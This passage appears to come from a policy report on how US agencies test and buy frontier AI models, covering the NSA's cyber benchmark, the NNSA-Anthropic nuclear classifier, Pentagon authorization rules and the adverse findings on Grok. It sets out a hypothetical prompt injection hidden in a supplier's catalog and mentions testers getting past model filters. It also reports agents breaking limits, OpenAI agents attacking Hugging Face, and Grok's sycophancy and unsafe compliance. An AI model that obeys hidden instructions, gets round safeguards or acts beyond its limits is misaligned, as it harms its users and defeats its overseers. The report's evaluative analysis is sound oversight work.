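### Dangerous and useful are different findings

The NSA's benchmark measures how dangerous a model's cyber skills are. It is not an acceptance test, in which a customer checks that a product meets their requirements. An acceptance test might measure whether an analyst with the model produces a correct summary of 50 intelligence reports faster than an analyst without it.

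The Pentagon would learn little from the NSA's decision about how useful a model would be to the analyst. Larch could break into every practice network and become a covered frontier model, but still invent sources in its summaries. A smaller model could fall far below the threshold and still summarize reports very well.

A presidential memorandum from 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, comes closer to setting acceptance criteria. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump told the national-security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerable means that users can direct the system's behavior. A model's score on hacking tests doesn't show whether it has any of these four properties. Trump also used the memorandum to ask for the most advanced models to be broadly available to national-security staff, and Defense One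 reports that this was to happen without delay. That puts pressure on anyone who wants more time for testing.

*The New York Times* reported in August that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Current and former officials said the agency was testing the defenses of US military networks and how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This is closer to an operational test than the benchmark is, because the NSA is trying the model on its own kind of work. It also means that the agency judging how dangerous a model's cyber skills are may want to use those skills. Its staff are qualified to judge this partly because they do such work themselves, but they may be reluctant to recommend anything that would delay their access.

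The NSA had also reviewed xAI's Grok in 2024, well before the order.

### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

The best-documented classified testing concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Anthropic and the NNSA began testing together whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic put a version of the model in a Top Secret computing environment, where NNSA specialists could red-team it with questions that would have been illegal to send to an ordinary chatbot. Neither organization has published the questions, the number of attempts or Claude's answers.

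The results are hard to interpret even for someone cleared to read them. If Claude gave no useful help, its safeguards may have worked, or it may never have learned the relevant facts. If it lacked the facts, the result could change when Anthropic trains a new model or a government customer adds classified documents, even if the safeguards stay the same.

The work led to a more public result in August 2025, when Anthropic announced a classifier that reads conversations with Claude and separates worrying ones about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic and the NNSA found a way to work together even though the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations.

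The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and generated hundreds of artificial prompts to test it. It shared the results with the NNSA, whose experts could compare the classifier's labels with the ones they expected, and then refined the classifier.

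In a preliminary test on more than 300 artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was about 96 percent.

The absence of false alarms in the test is weak evidence that the classifier rarely produces them. If the figures all come from one set of 300 prompts, every mistake was a missed dangerous question, and dangerous questions must have made up about three-quarters of the set (0.04 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.77), leaving only about 70 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless questions would still have about a 6 percent chance of flagging none of the 70 (0.96⁷⁰ ≈ 0.06). With millions of users, a 4 percent false-alarm rate would mean many harmless questions were flagged.

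When Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic, some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East triggered false alarms. The company used a second step, which summarizes related conversations together, to recognize them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team, who were trying harmful prompts without knowing that it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic has not published an error rate for real conversations. To calculate one, it would need to know which conversations were truly dangerous. The artificial prompts also don't show how the classifier handles a determined user who disguises each request, as CAISI's testers did to get past other Anthropic filters.

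Anthropic has not said whether the classifier runs on Claude Gov. It might obstruct the work of weapons scientists who use Claude Gov, and Anthropic could not see its alerts on an air-gapped network.

The other three companies with 2025 Pentagon awards do not appear to have published a comparable arrangement with the NNSA. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google and OpenAI, so that others could build similar classifiers. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to supply models to the national laboratories, including for work on nuclear security, but this does not show that the laboratories test its models for dangerous knowledge. The laboratories in CAISI's taskforce may also have tested other companies' models. There is no public evidence that an NNSA finding has stopped a release or a purchase.

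### Who should check the NSA's judgment

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu objects to the NSA director both setting the standard for a covered frontier model and deciding whether a model meets it. Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark contained faulty questions, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold without its developer or the public being able to notice.

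She proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as outside assessors. These are nonprofits that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Her candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four already have secure facilities, technical staff, and experience with AI and cybersecurity.

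Unlike many commercial testers, the centers don't depend on developers for income, because their agreements restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to accept it.

She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none. Without criteria, a company the government rejects cannot tell whether it was unqualified or out of favor.

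The centers would be independent of the developers but less independent of the Pentagon, which pays for much of their work. The NSA sponsors the center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Assessors there could probably find a technical error in the benchmark, but might hesitate to tell the NSA, their main customer, that its whole approach was wrong. MITRE or Lincoln Laboratory would therefore be somewhat more convincing choices.

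Liu concedes that an additional assessor would require time and money, though she considers both manageable. But the government has at most 30 days with a model, so a center that needed two weeks to repeat the tests would use almost half that time, and a developer might decide that volunteering was not worth the delay. Much of the benefit would remain if the center instead checked the benchmark between releases. It could look for faulty questions, have its own staff attempt the tasks, and re-mark a sample of old answers to see whether it reached the same scores. It would then need to examine an individual model only when the result was close to the threshold or in dispute.

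Secrecy is a weaker objection, because Liu's assessors would have clearances and the public would not see the test questions. But each new organization increases the risk of a leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers, and another copy of an unreleased model would give them another target. An assessor could avoid creating that target by working inside the NSA's own facilities.

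The agencies have already published some of their work without giving away secrets. Engineers without security clearances used the NNSA's list of warning signs to build a filter. In autumn 2026, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, CAISI and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that break their limits during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The NSA could also publish how many models it has tested, how long the tests took and whether anyone outside the agency has checked the benchmark.

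Congress or the president may still change the arrangement. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership (Fortune, 2026). The president's Super Intelligence Force, established on 4 October, has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee the technology, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). That makes its recommendations due at the beginning of February 2027. The force's head, Jay Clayton, has said that a central priority is incident reporting by companies, which the August framework left out.

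## How the Pentagon tests and approves what it buys

The NSA's benchmark may show that a model is dangerous, but the Pentagon also needs to know whether the model answers a supply officer's questions correctly. Several Pentagon offices could test this, but only security officials clearly have to review a language model before staff can use it. They judge whether the system and its data are safe enough from intruders.

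### Who must act and who may

Every system on a Pentagon network needs a security authorization, called an authorization to operate. For a commercial cloud service, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, usually first approves the host for a particular Impact Level. An authorizing official in the organization that wants the service then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

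*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the Department of Defense's general rules for operational tests. Each military service has a test organization, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, that must run operational tests of the systems the service acquires. Testers must use a version like the one troops will receive, give it to trained operators and include the people who would defend it against a cyberattack. These rules apply to systems and services that come through the department's established acquisition processes. It is unclear whether that includes a chatbot supplied under one of the 2025 prototype agreements.

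The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads a small office that checks this work. The director chooses which systems go on an oversight list, monitors their tests and reports on them independently. The law requires this oversight for the largest weapons programs, but a $200 million agreement falls below the cost threshold. The director can choose to add smaller programs to the list. The officials who approve a program must consider the director's reports, but they can still approve it after a negative one.

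The CDAO's formal role in testing is to issue guidance and help develop common tools. It has more influence in practice, because it deals with the companies and could presumably decline to put a model on GenAI.mil.

| Office | Part in testing | Must it act before staff use a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizing official | Accepts or rejects the security risk | Yes |
| DISA | Approves cloud hosts; builds the environment for GenAI.mil | Usually, for a commercial cloud host |
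| NSA | Looks for ways into and out of that environment | It does for GenAI.mil, according to an unnamed former official |
| CDAO | Issues guidance and tools | No known duty to test a model's answers |
| Service test organizations | Run operational tests | Only if the rules cover the system |
| DOT&E | Oversees selected tests | Only for systems on its list |

### The cuts at the operational test office

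On 27 May 2025, seven weeks before the CDAO announced its agreements with the four developers, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts at DOT&E. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilian positions, only one of which could be a senior executive, and 15 military personnel. Hegseth also gave officials seven days to end the contracts that supplied the office's extra staff. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

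News reports differ on the size of the cut because they start from different numbers. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) instead uses the office's 126 authorized civilian positions. Hegseth's limit of 30 civilians was a 63 percent cut from the number working there, or 76 percent from the number authorized. By September 2025, staffing had partly recovered, to 45 positions.

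Even at $250,000 a year each, 96 civilian positions would account for only $24 million of the promised $300 million saving. The rest would presumably have to come from spending less on the contractors who supported the office's work.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its 2025 list. Staff told auditors that they had been given more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

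The GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require oversight of programs outside the largest class. Its review covered weapons rather than language models, but an office that lacks specialists for the weapons already on its list is unlikely to volunteer to examine a language model.

### How a model reaches GenAI.mil

When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, Gemini for Government was the only product on it. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the portal.

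OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would be added to the portal. In June a company official expected it in "early July", but it arrived on 31 August, almost seven months after the announcement. Grok arrived the same day. The Pentagon had signed the agreement to add Grok more than eight months earlier, around the time the portal opened.

Nextgov reports that "months of security testing" preceded ChatGPT's arrival. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests, speaking anonymously, called preparing a model for the portal "arduous". Engineers have to find enough computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask it. DISA builds this environment, while the NSA looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The official described the process in general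 terms, so it is unclear which step delayed ChatGPT past July.

Of the publicly described steps in the process, the NSA's search for ways out comes closest to testing the model's behavior. It is a sensible precaution, especially after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But nobody has described a test of whether ChatGPT's answers were correct, or whether hidden instructions in a document could make it act against its user's interests.

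The Department of War does not mention any test of ChatGPT Mil's answers in its release on the product. Grok, which the Pentagon accepted despite warnings about its behavior, has the same IL5 accreditation. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) may have tested both products' answers without announcing it.

A test before launch could not have covered everything that staff now use. ChatGPT Mil lets them build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with standing instructions for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. Each can behave differently from the product the Pentagon approved.

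### What an authorization leaves out

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical model, runs on an IL5 host, and a supply officer asks it how long a type of medical kit can be stored. Larch answers five years, but the correct answer is three. Only people with accounts can log in, the data is encrypted, and no intruder has touched the server. The authorizing official was right to approve the host, but a field hospital may still receive expired kits because of Larch's wrong answer.

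The officer then uploads a supplier's catalog and asks Larch to compare prices. The supplier has hidden a line of white text on a white page, instructing any AI that reads it to recommend this supplier. The officer has permission to use the portal and upload the file, so the access controls don't block either action, and Larch may follow the hidden instruction.

Authorization helps limit the damage. An official can approve Larch on the condition that it cannot send messages or reach other databases, so a hijacked Larch can only give bad advice. If the official allows it to place orders, the same hidden line could make it spend money. Such conditions matter more as the Pentagon gives models more tools, but they don't make the models' answers more accurate.

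### Guidance written for other kinds of AI

Under the Pentagon's own guidance, a secure host is not enough. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes between testing a model alone, inside a larger system, and on realistic missions against realistic adversaries. Testers could first ask Larch a set of supply questions and check its answers. They could then connect it to the supply database and see whether it retrieves the right records. Finally, officers could use it for a week's orders while a red team plants misleading documents in their files.

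In December 2024 the office added a toolkit for generative AI. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), it guides project leaders through each stage of a product's life and has 33 more tools than the general version. A prescreening guide helps them decide whether they need generative AI. This is useful for questions like the one about medical kits, because an ordinary database can look up a storage limit without inventing one.

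The CDAO describes the toolkit as a technical resource for a "federated approach", in which individual offices govern their own projects. The general version, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, includes gates at which projects should check their progress, but often lets them define the measures and pass marks. Projects need different standards because an error rate that is tolerable in travel forms could be disastrous in drug doses, but this freedom also means that an office eager to use a model can set itself an easy test.

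The Defense Department's most detailed rules for operational tests of AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and it should include unfamiliar situations and allow for erroneous inputs. They evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. They measure how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. They also consider how it performs under adversarial attack.

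Almost all of this would suit a language model, but the manual as issued in December 2024 explicitly excludes generative AI. The department planned to extend it to such systems once test procedures for them had matured.

This exclusion does not cancel the general duty to run operational tests. If the Army puts Larch inside a new command system, Army testers may still have to test that system, but they would have to work out for themselves how to score Larch's answers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests during development, could help them somewhat.

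Rules for security tests have developed further. In March 2026 the Pentagon issued a manual on testing its systems for cyber weaknesses during development (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

### The 30-day deadline

Hegseth set a much faster pace in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". He also listed testing, certification and authorizations to operate among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate when they slow experiments and fielding. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, so it could waive parts of the department's own test rules.

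Hegseth linked one test of the models' answers to purchasing. He gave the CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as another primary criterion for buying models. The instruction appears in a passage about keeping ideological "tuning" out of the models, and he did not define objectivity. A benchmark that measured only political slant would not detect Larch's mistake about the medical kits.

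The deadline is hard to reconcile with how long authorizations take. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) finds that they routinely take three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, presented the paper at an acquisition conference. He points out that an Army authorization for an office network does not cover devices in the field, which need a separate assessment. In his view, the Barrier Removal Board can only deal with delays one at a time after they arise. He wants a standing process for one service to accept a model that another has certified.

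The deadline may still be achievable despite ChatGPT's long wait. DISA and the NSA had to deal with a new environment, and replacing the model inside it with a newer one may be much quicker. Testers could also gain time by starting before the public release, as CAISI often does. The OpenAI model behind ChatGPT Mil is unnamed, so outsiders cannot check whether it was less than 30 days old.

### What Congress has required

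Congress added some duties in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which became law on 18 December 2025. Courtney's paper summarizes three relevant sections.

Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a policy on AI security and governance. The policy must address prompt injection (attacks through hidden instructions), jailbreaks, data leaks and tampering with the model. If the department carries this out well, a future authorizing official would have to ask about prompt injections such as an instruction hidden in a supplier's catalog. Section 1513 requires a framework of AI security standards that extends the department's existing ones.

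Section 1533 comes closest to requiring tests of whether models work. It required the secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to assess and oversee AI models. The team must write a department-wide framework with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. Courtney describes this as a duty to develop standards and does not mention any ban on using unassessed models. The Pentagon's release on ChatGPT Mil, issued at least two months after the team was due, does not mention the team or its framework.

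A common framework could also reduce repeated work. Each service now decides for itself how many trials a tester needs and which attacks to include. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine faults, the Navy does not have to read the results before testing the model on ship turbines. Courtney accepts that different uses need different tests, but argues that the services should at least agree on what counts as good evidence.

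### What 300 correct answers prove

A tester gives Larch 300 supply questions, chosen at random from the questions officers really ask, and Larch answers all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

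Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/n, which here gives 3/300, also 1 percent. Larch's true failure rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate of nearly 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. At 100,000 prompts a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 failures daily. This is modest traffic for GenAI.mil, which had gained 1.7 million users by the end of August, according to MeriTalk. If only 6 percent of them asked one question each, the portal would receive about 100,000 prompts. To lower the bound to ten failures a day, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

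Even the 1 percent bound holds only if the trials are independent and the markers recognize every mistake, and both conditions are hard to meet. If the tester wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, the trials are not independent. If Larch treats every rewording alike, the test contains only 30 real trials, and the bound rises to about 10 percent. If markers notice only half of the mistakes, the bound doubles from 1 to 2 percent.

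The tasks may also change. Suppose officers start using Larch for questions about repair manuals, which the tester never included, and these questions make up a tenth of all prompts. If Larch gets a fifth of them wrong, they alone would produce 2,000 failures a day, twice what the bound allowed. The test was sound, but it used a different mix of questions. Replacing the model every month would have a similar effect.

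The bound is almost meaningless against an adversary because it assumes that prompts arrive at random. An attacker looks for a prompt that works and then reuses it. If a hidden instruction succeeded in only one of 10,000 possible wordings, 300 random trials would almost certainly miss it. Once the attacker found that wording, the failure rate for documents containing it could be close to 100 percent. Red-teaming is a better way to look for such weaknesses, but a red team that finds none has not established a failure rate either.

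### Fielding first or testing first

Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants to give users the models, gather feedback "within days not years" and update the models faster than an adversary can adapt. The CDAO also valued user feedback before he took office. Margaret Palmieri, then its deputy head, said its most successful AI projects let users mark answers as right or wrong in the product itself, according to MeriTalk.

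The arithmetic partly supports them. If Larch fails on 1 percent of 100,000 prompts on its first day and users report one failure in 20, the CDAO receives 50 reports that day. A 300-prompt test has a 5 percent chance of missing the problem. Users also try tasks that no tester would have thought of, so feedback would quickly reveal the trouble with repair manuals.

But people can report only the mistakes they notice. The officer who asked about the medical kits did not know the answer and has no reason to mark "five years" as wrong. A good attacker also tries to keep the user from noticing anything. Feedback therefore works best for common, obvious errors and worst for errors that do harm because people believe them.

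Hegseth's measures of success could make this worse. He ordered that decisions to fund or abandon AI projects be based mainly on how much people use them and on their effect on the mission. A model that gives quick, confident and wrong answers may be very popular. Measuring the effect on the mission, for example by counting orders returned because of a mistake, could correct for that, but it is harder than counting users.

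The case for fielding first is strongest when a person can check the result and a mistake is easy to reverse. Much of the work on GenAI.mil, such as drafting letters and summarizing policies, fits that description. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they don't want the portal's models used in combat. The case is much weaker for an agent that places orders or an application that helps choose targets, because a mistake may cause harm before feedback can be used to correct it.

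A basic test before release would take little time in either case. If an expert needs ten minutes to mark each answer, marking 300 answers takes 50 hours, which two people can finish in less than a week. The 30-day deadline is therefore a poor reason to skip such a test, though it leaves little time for a full operational test with real users.

The two approaches also work well together. In a separate review of weapons testing, the GAO recommended involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' views throughout. The CDAO could do something similar by having experts grade a random sample of real answers each month. This would catch wrong answers that users had believed and keep the testing current as their tasks change.

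### The CDAO's website

It has become harder to find out who at the CDAO would be responsible for such work. After changing its name in November 2026, the office removed most details of its staff and structure from its website. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by 24 November the leadership page listed only the office's head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions had named other officials and their positions.

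Pentagon spokespeople also declined to confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that the military uses for intelligence and command. An unnamed source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer runs it, and suggested that several other senior posts are vacant. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI start-up, called reorganizing normal but said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". A former military official warned that without transparency, the military could misuse AI.

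The Pentagon may have security reasons for withholding names, but it could still publish a list of positions. A soldier who finds a serious fault in a model, or a member of Congress who wants to know how the office tested it, currently cannot tell from the website whether anyone is in charge of testing.

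## Grok: adverse findings and the decision to buy

Before Grok reached GenAI.mil, staff in at least three parts of the government had reported problems with it. The Pentagon still agreed in December 2025 to put Grok on the portal and in February 2026 to allow its use on classified systems. Most public information about the findings comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (27 February 2026), which relied heavily on unnamed sources. No agency appears to have released the underlying reports.

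| Date | Findings and warnings | Decisions to buy or use |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | NSA finds security concerns particular to Grok | Some Pentagon offices avoid it |
| By January 2025 | CDAO has doubts about xAI's data, safeguards and red-teaming | CDAO declines to use Grok |
| July 2025 | Grok posts antisemitic comments on X | CDAO signs its agreement with xAI |
| September 2025 | GSA finds Grok 4 usable within its guidelines | GSA offers it to agencies for 42 cents |
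| December 2025 to January 2026 | Head of GSA warns the White House | Pentagon agrees to put Grok on GenAI.mil |
| By February 2026 | GSA team reports that Grok 4 falls short; Pentagon staff have sent critical memos | Pentagon signs an agreement for classified use |
| May 2026 | No new finding reported | Pentagon includes SpaceX, xAI's owner, in its classified-network agreements |
| 31 August 2026 | No new finding reported | Grok arrives on GenAI.mil |

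The Pentagon's head of responsible AI left in mid-February 2026, two weeks before the Journal published its article. Some later accounts make the order of events unclear. The Insider, a Russian news site, mentions the NSA's review of November 2024 and then says he left "two weeks earlier", which makes it seem that he left before the review.

### What the testers reported

The NSA's classified review covered several large language models. People familiar with the review told the Journal that the agency had found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with the others, including Claude. The nature of the concerns, the NSA's method and the version of Grok it tested remain secret, though the version cannot have been Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

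During the Biden administration, the CDAO declined to pursue any use of Grok, partly because of objections to xAI itself. According to the Journal's sources, xAI's training data was difficult to trace, the safeguards were weak, and the company had done too little red-teaming. Grok also did not follow federal standards for responsible AI. Less than six months after that administration ended, the same office signed its agreement with xAI. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to the secretary of defense cites a former defense employee who told NBC News that xAI had been a late addition to the group of four.

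In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, Zach Whitman, the GSA's chief AI officer, described how the agency tests models. His staff first run a model without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), then with a normal one, and finally with a "negative" one, which presumably pushes the model toward bad behavior. A safety board considers the results for a whole family of models, so it considered Grok 3 and Grok 4 together.

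The first known test result was favorable. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X after someone apparently added an instruction telling it not to "shy away" from certain claims. The GSA's team tried to reproduce the problem, looked for its cause and tested for systematic bias. A GSA official then said agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025).

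The second result came from a GSA team. By February 2026, the team had circulated a report to the agency's top officials concluding that Grok 4 fell short of the safety and alignment expectations for general federal use. In a passage quoted by the Journal, the team attributed the failures to "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". In other words, Grok too often helped with requests it should have refused, at least when it ran without added protections. The number of prompts and the failure rate are not public.

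Secondary accounts also disagree about who made another criticism. The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff* says the GSA report called Grok sycophantic, meaning too eager to please its user, and easily corrupted by biased data. The Insider attributes this view to the GSA's head, Ed Forst, and his staff. The criticism may therefore be an official's summary rather than something the team measured.

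The GSA's two results could both be correct. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical model, answers 40 of 100 dangerous requests without instructions or filters, and four with both. A tester could fairly report that Larch tends to comply with unsafe requests, and an agency could still allow staff to use the protected version for limited purposes. Alternatively, xAI may have changed Grok between the tests, or the GSA may have made its tests harder. Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

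At the Pentagon, the objections came from the staff of Matthew Johnson, the chief of responsible AI. They questioned whether Grok met government ethics and standards, and circulated memos on its safety problems up the chain of command. It is unclear whether they had tested Grok themselves or relied on other people's results. People familiar with Johnson's departure told the Journal that he left partly because he thought safety and governance had become an afterthought. Johnson did not confirm this, but referred the newspaper to a post in which he praised his team for its work in "impossible situations".

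The Journal's sources also described recent tests in which Grok was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model depends on. They did not identify the tester or the version of Grok. In December 2025, the Department of War announced in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* that Grok would give staff "real‑time global insights" from X. Anyone can post on X, so an adversary could plant false reports there for Grok to find, and the weakness could therefore matter more for Grok than for its rivals. The department did not mention the feature when it launched Grok in August 2026, and may have dropped it.

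### The replies

Forst took his concerns about Grok to White House officials in late December and early January, according to The Insider. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, contacted a senior executive at xAI, who assured her that the company was working on the problems. The answer satisfied her. Neither side has published a list of the problems, a deadline for fixing them or evidence that xAI did so.

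xAI had also explained the antisemitic posts to members of Congress. It blamed an "unintended update" to the chatbot's code, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon’s use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* (2026). This is plausible, but it should not fully reassure a buyer, because a company that changed its model's behavior by accident once could do it again. A buyer would want to know how xAI now checks an update before releasing it.

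A GSA official replied that the government version of Grok is separate from the public one. This is a good answer to the incident on X, which an instruction in the public product apparently caused, but a weaker one to the GSA's own report, because the team found the problem in unguarded configurations. The government version probably shares that tendency if it uses the same underlying model, so only a test of the complete product could show whether its protections are adequate. An article in Lawfare points out that the public cannot see what such versions contain or the results of any government tests of them.

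Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, told the Journal that the agency had evaluated xAI's models rigorously and followed its procedures. He said it remained determined to keep Grok "on schedule", which probably refers to the Multiple Award Schedule, the GSA's catalog for federal buyers. The GSA was, however, more cautious with USAi, its own platform where agencies try out models. In early 2026, GSA officials received instructions to put xAI's logo on USAi, but Grok itself stayed off the platform, largely because of safety concerns, though other agencies could still buy it for 42 cents.

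No published retest appears to support any of these replies. The GSA's favorable result came before its unfavorable one, so the favorable result is not evidence that xAI fixed the faults. xAI's testing agreement with CAISI dates from May 2026, after the Pentagon had approved Grok for classified use, and CAISI has not published an evaluation of Grok. The GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of Grok and three rival products that spring, but they used the consumer version of Grok.

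### Classified use and GenAI.mil

On 23 February 2026, a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement for classified use of Grok. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that Claude was then the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems, and that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for "all lawful purposes". xAI accepted that condition. The Pentagon was considering penalties against Anthropic, so it might soon have needed a replacement for Claude.

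Axios also wrote that Grok was already available on unclassified military systems. It may have been in use elsewhere, but it was not yet on GenAI.mil. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told the Journal that the department looked forward to deploying it there "in the very near future". He called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies and did not address the findings.

The Department of War gave similar reasons when Grok finally reached the portal on 31 August, citing the model's IL5 accreditation and the benefits of eliminating "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. An unnamed official told Vincent that a range of products would help staff "act with confidence" and that the department was fielding capabilities "faster than our adversaries can adapt".

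Avoiding dependence on one supplier is a sound reason to buy from several. When parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, a second supplier would have reduced the disruption. But that reason applies equally to any competent product, so it doesn't resolve the testers' objections to Grok. Neither does the IL5 accreditation, which concerns the protection of data.

Some people doubted that Grok could replace Claude. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal that the two were not "peers in performance" on everything the department needs. In May, a Pentagon source told Reuters that many staff preferred competitors' tools (*Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story*, 2026). Engineers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used Gemini for engineering analysis and Claude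 for coding, but generally did not use Grok.

A model that is unsuitable for general use can still be good at a particular job. The Journal reports that US officials found Grok effective at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model that rarely refuses may even help a player think like a ruthless opponent. The Pentagon could have reconciled the purchase with the GSA's conclusion about general federal use by approving Grok only for such work. But GenAI.mil is open to all three million of the department's personnel, and the department suggested using Grok there for market research and supply-chain management.

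### Questions from Congress

Six Democratic senators wrote to Secretary Hegseth on 9 February, two weeks before the news of the classified agreement. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Jon Ossoff (2026), they asked whether the department had reviewed Grok's past incidents before announcing its purchase, and whether it had compared Grok comprehensively with other products. They also asked whether X, SpaceX or anyone else would have access to military users' prompts and Grok's answers. They wanted a reply by 2 March.

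In her letter of 15 March, Warren asked the Pentagon to summarize the concerns raised by the NSA, the GSA and Johnson, and to explain what it had done about each. She also asked whether it had tested and evaluated Grok "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts", and how it would keep the model from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. She requested a reply from Hegseth by 30 March, unclassified as far as possible.

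No reply to either letter appears to be public. The Pentagon may have answered privately, particularly about the NSA's classified review. The Pentagon announced the larger group of classified-network agreements, including one with SpaceX, nearly seven weeks after Warren wrote.

### Why the findings did not settle the matter

A new model can resolve some objections to Grok, but not objections to xAI's practices. If the NSA found that Grok was unusually easy to hijack, xAI could have fixed this in a later model, but that would not have resolved any concern about how the company handled its customers' data. The CDAO's complaint about too little red-teaming also concerned the company's practices, so it would still apply until xAI changed them. The GSA's finding concerned Grok 4 itself, so any replacement needs a new test. The Pentagon has not said which version of Grok is on GenAI.mil, so outsiders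 cannot tell whether it is the one the GSA tested.

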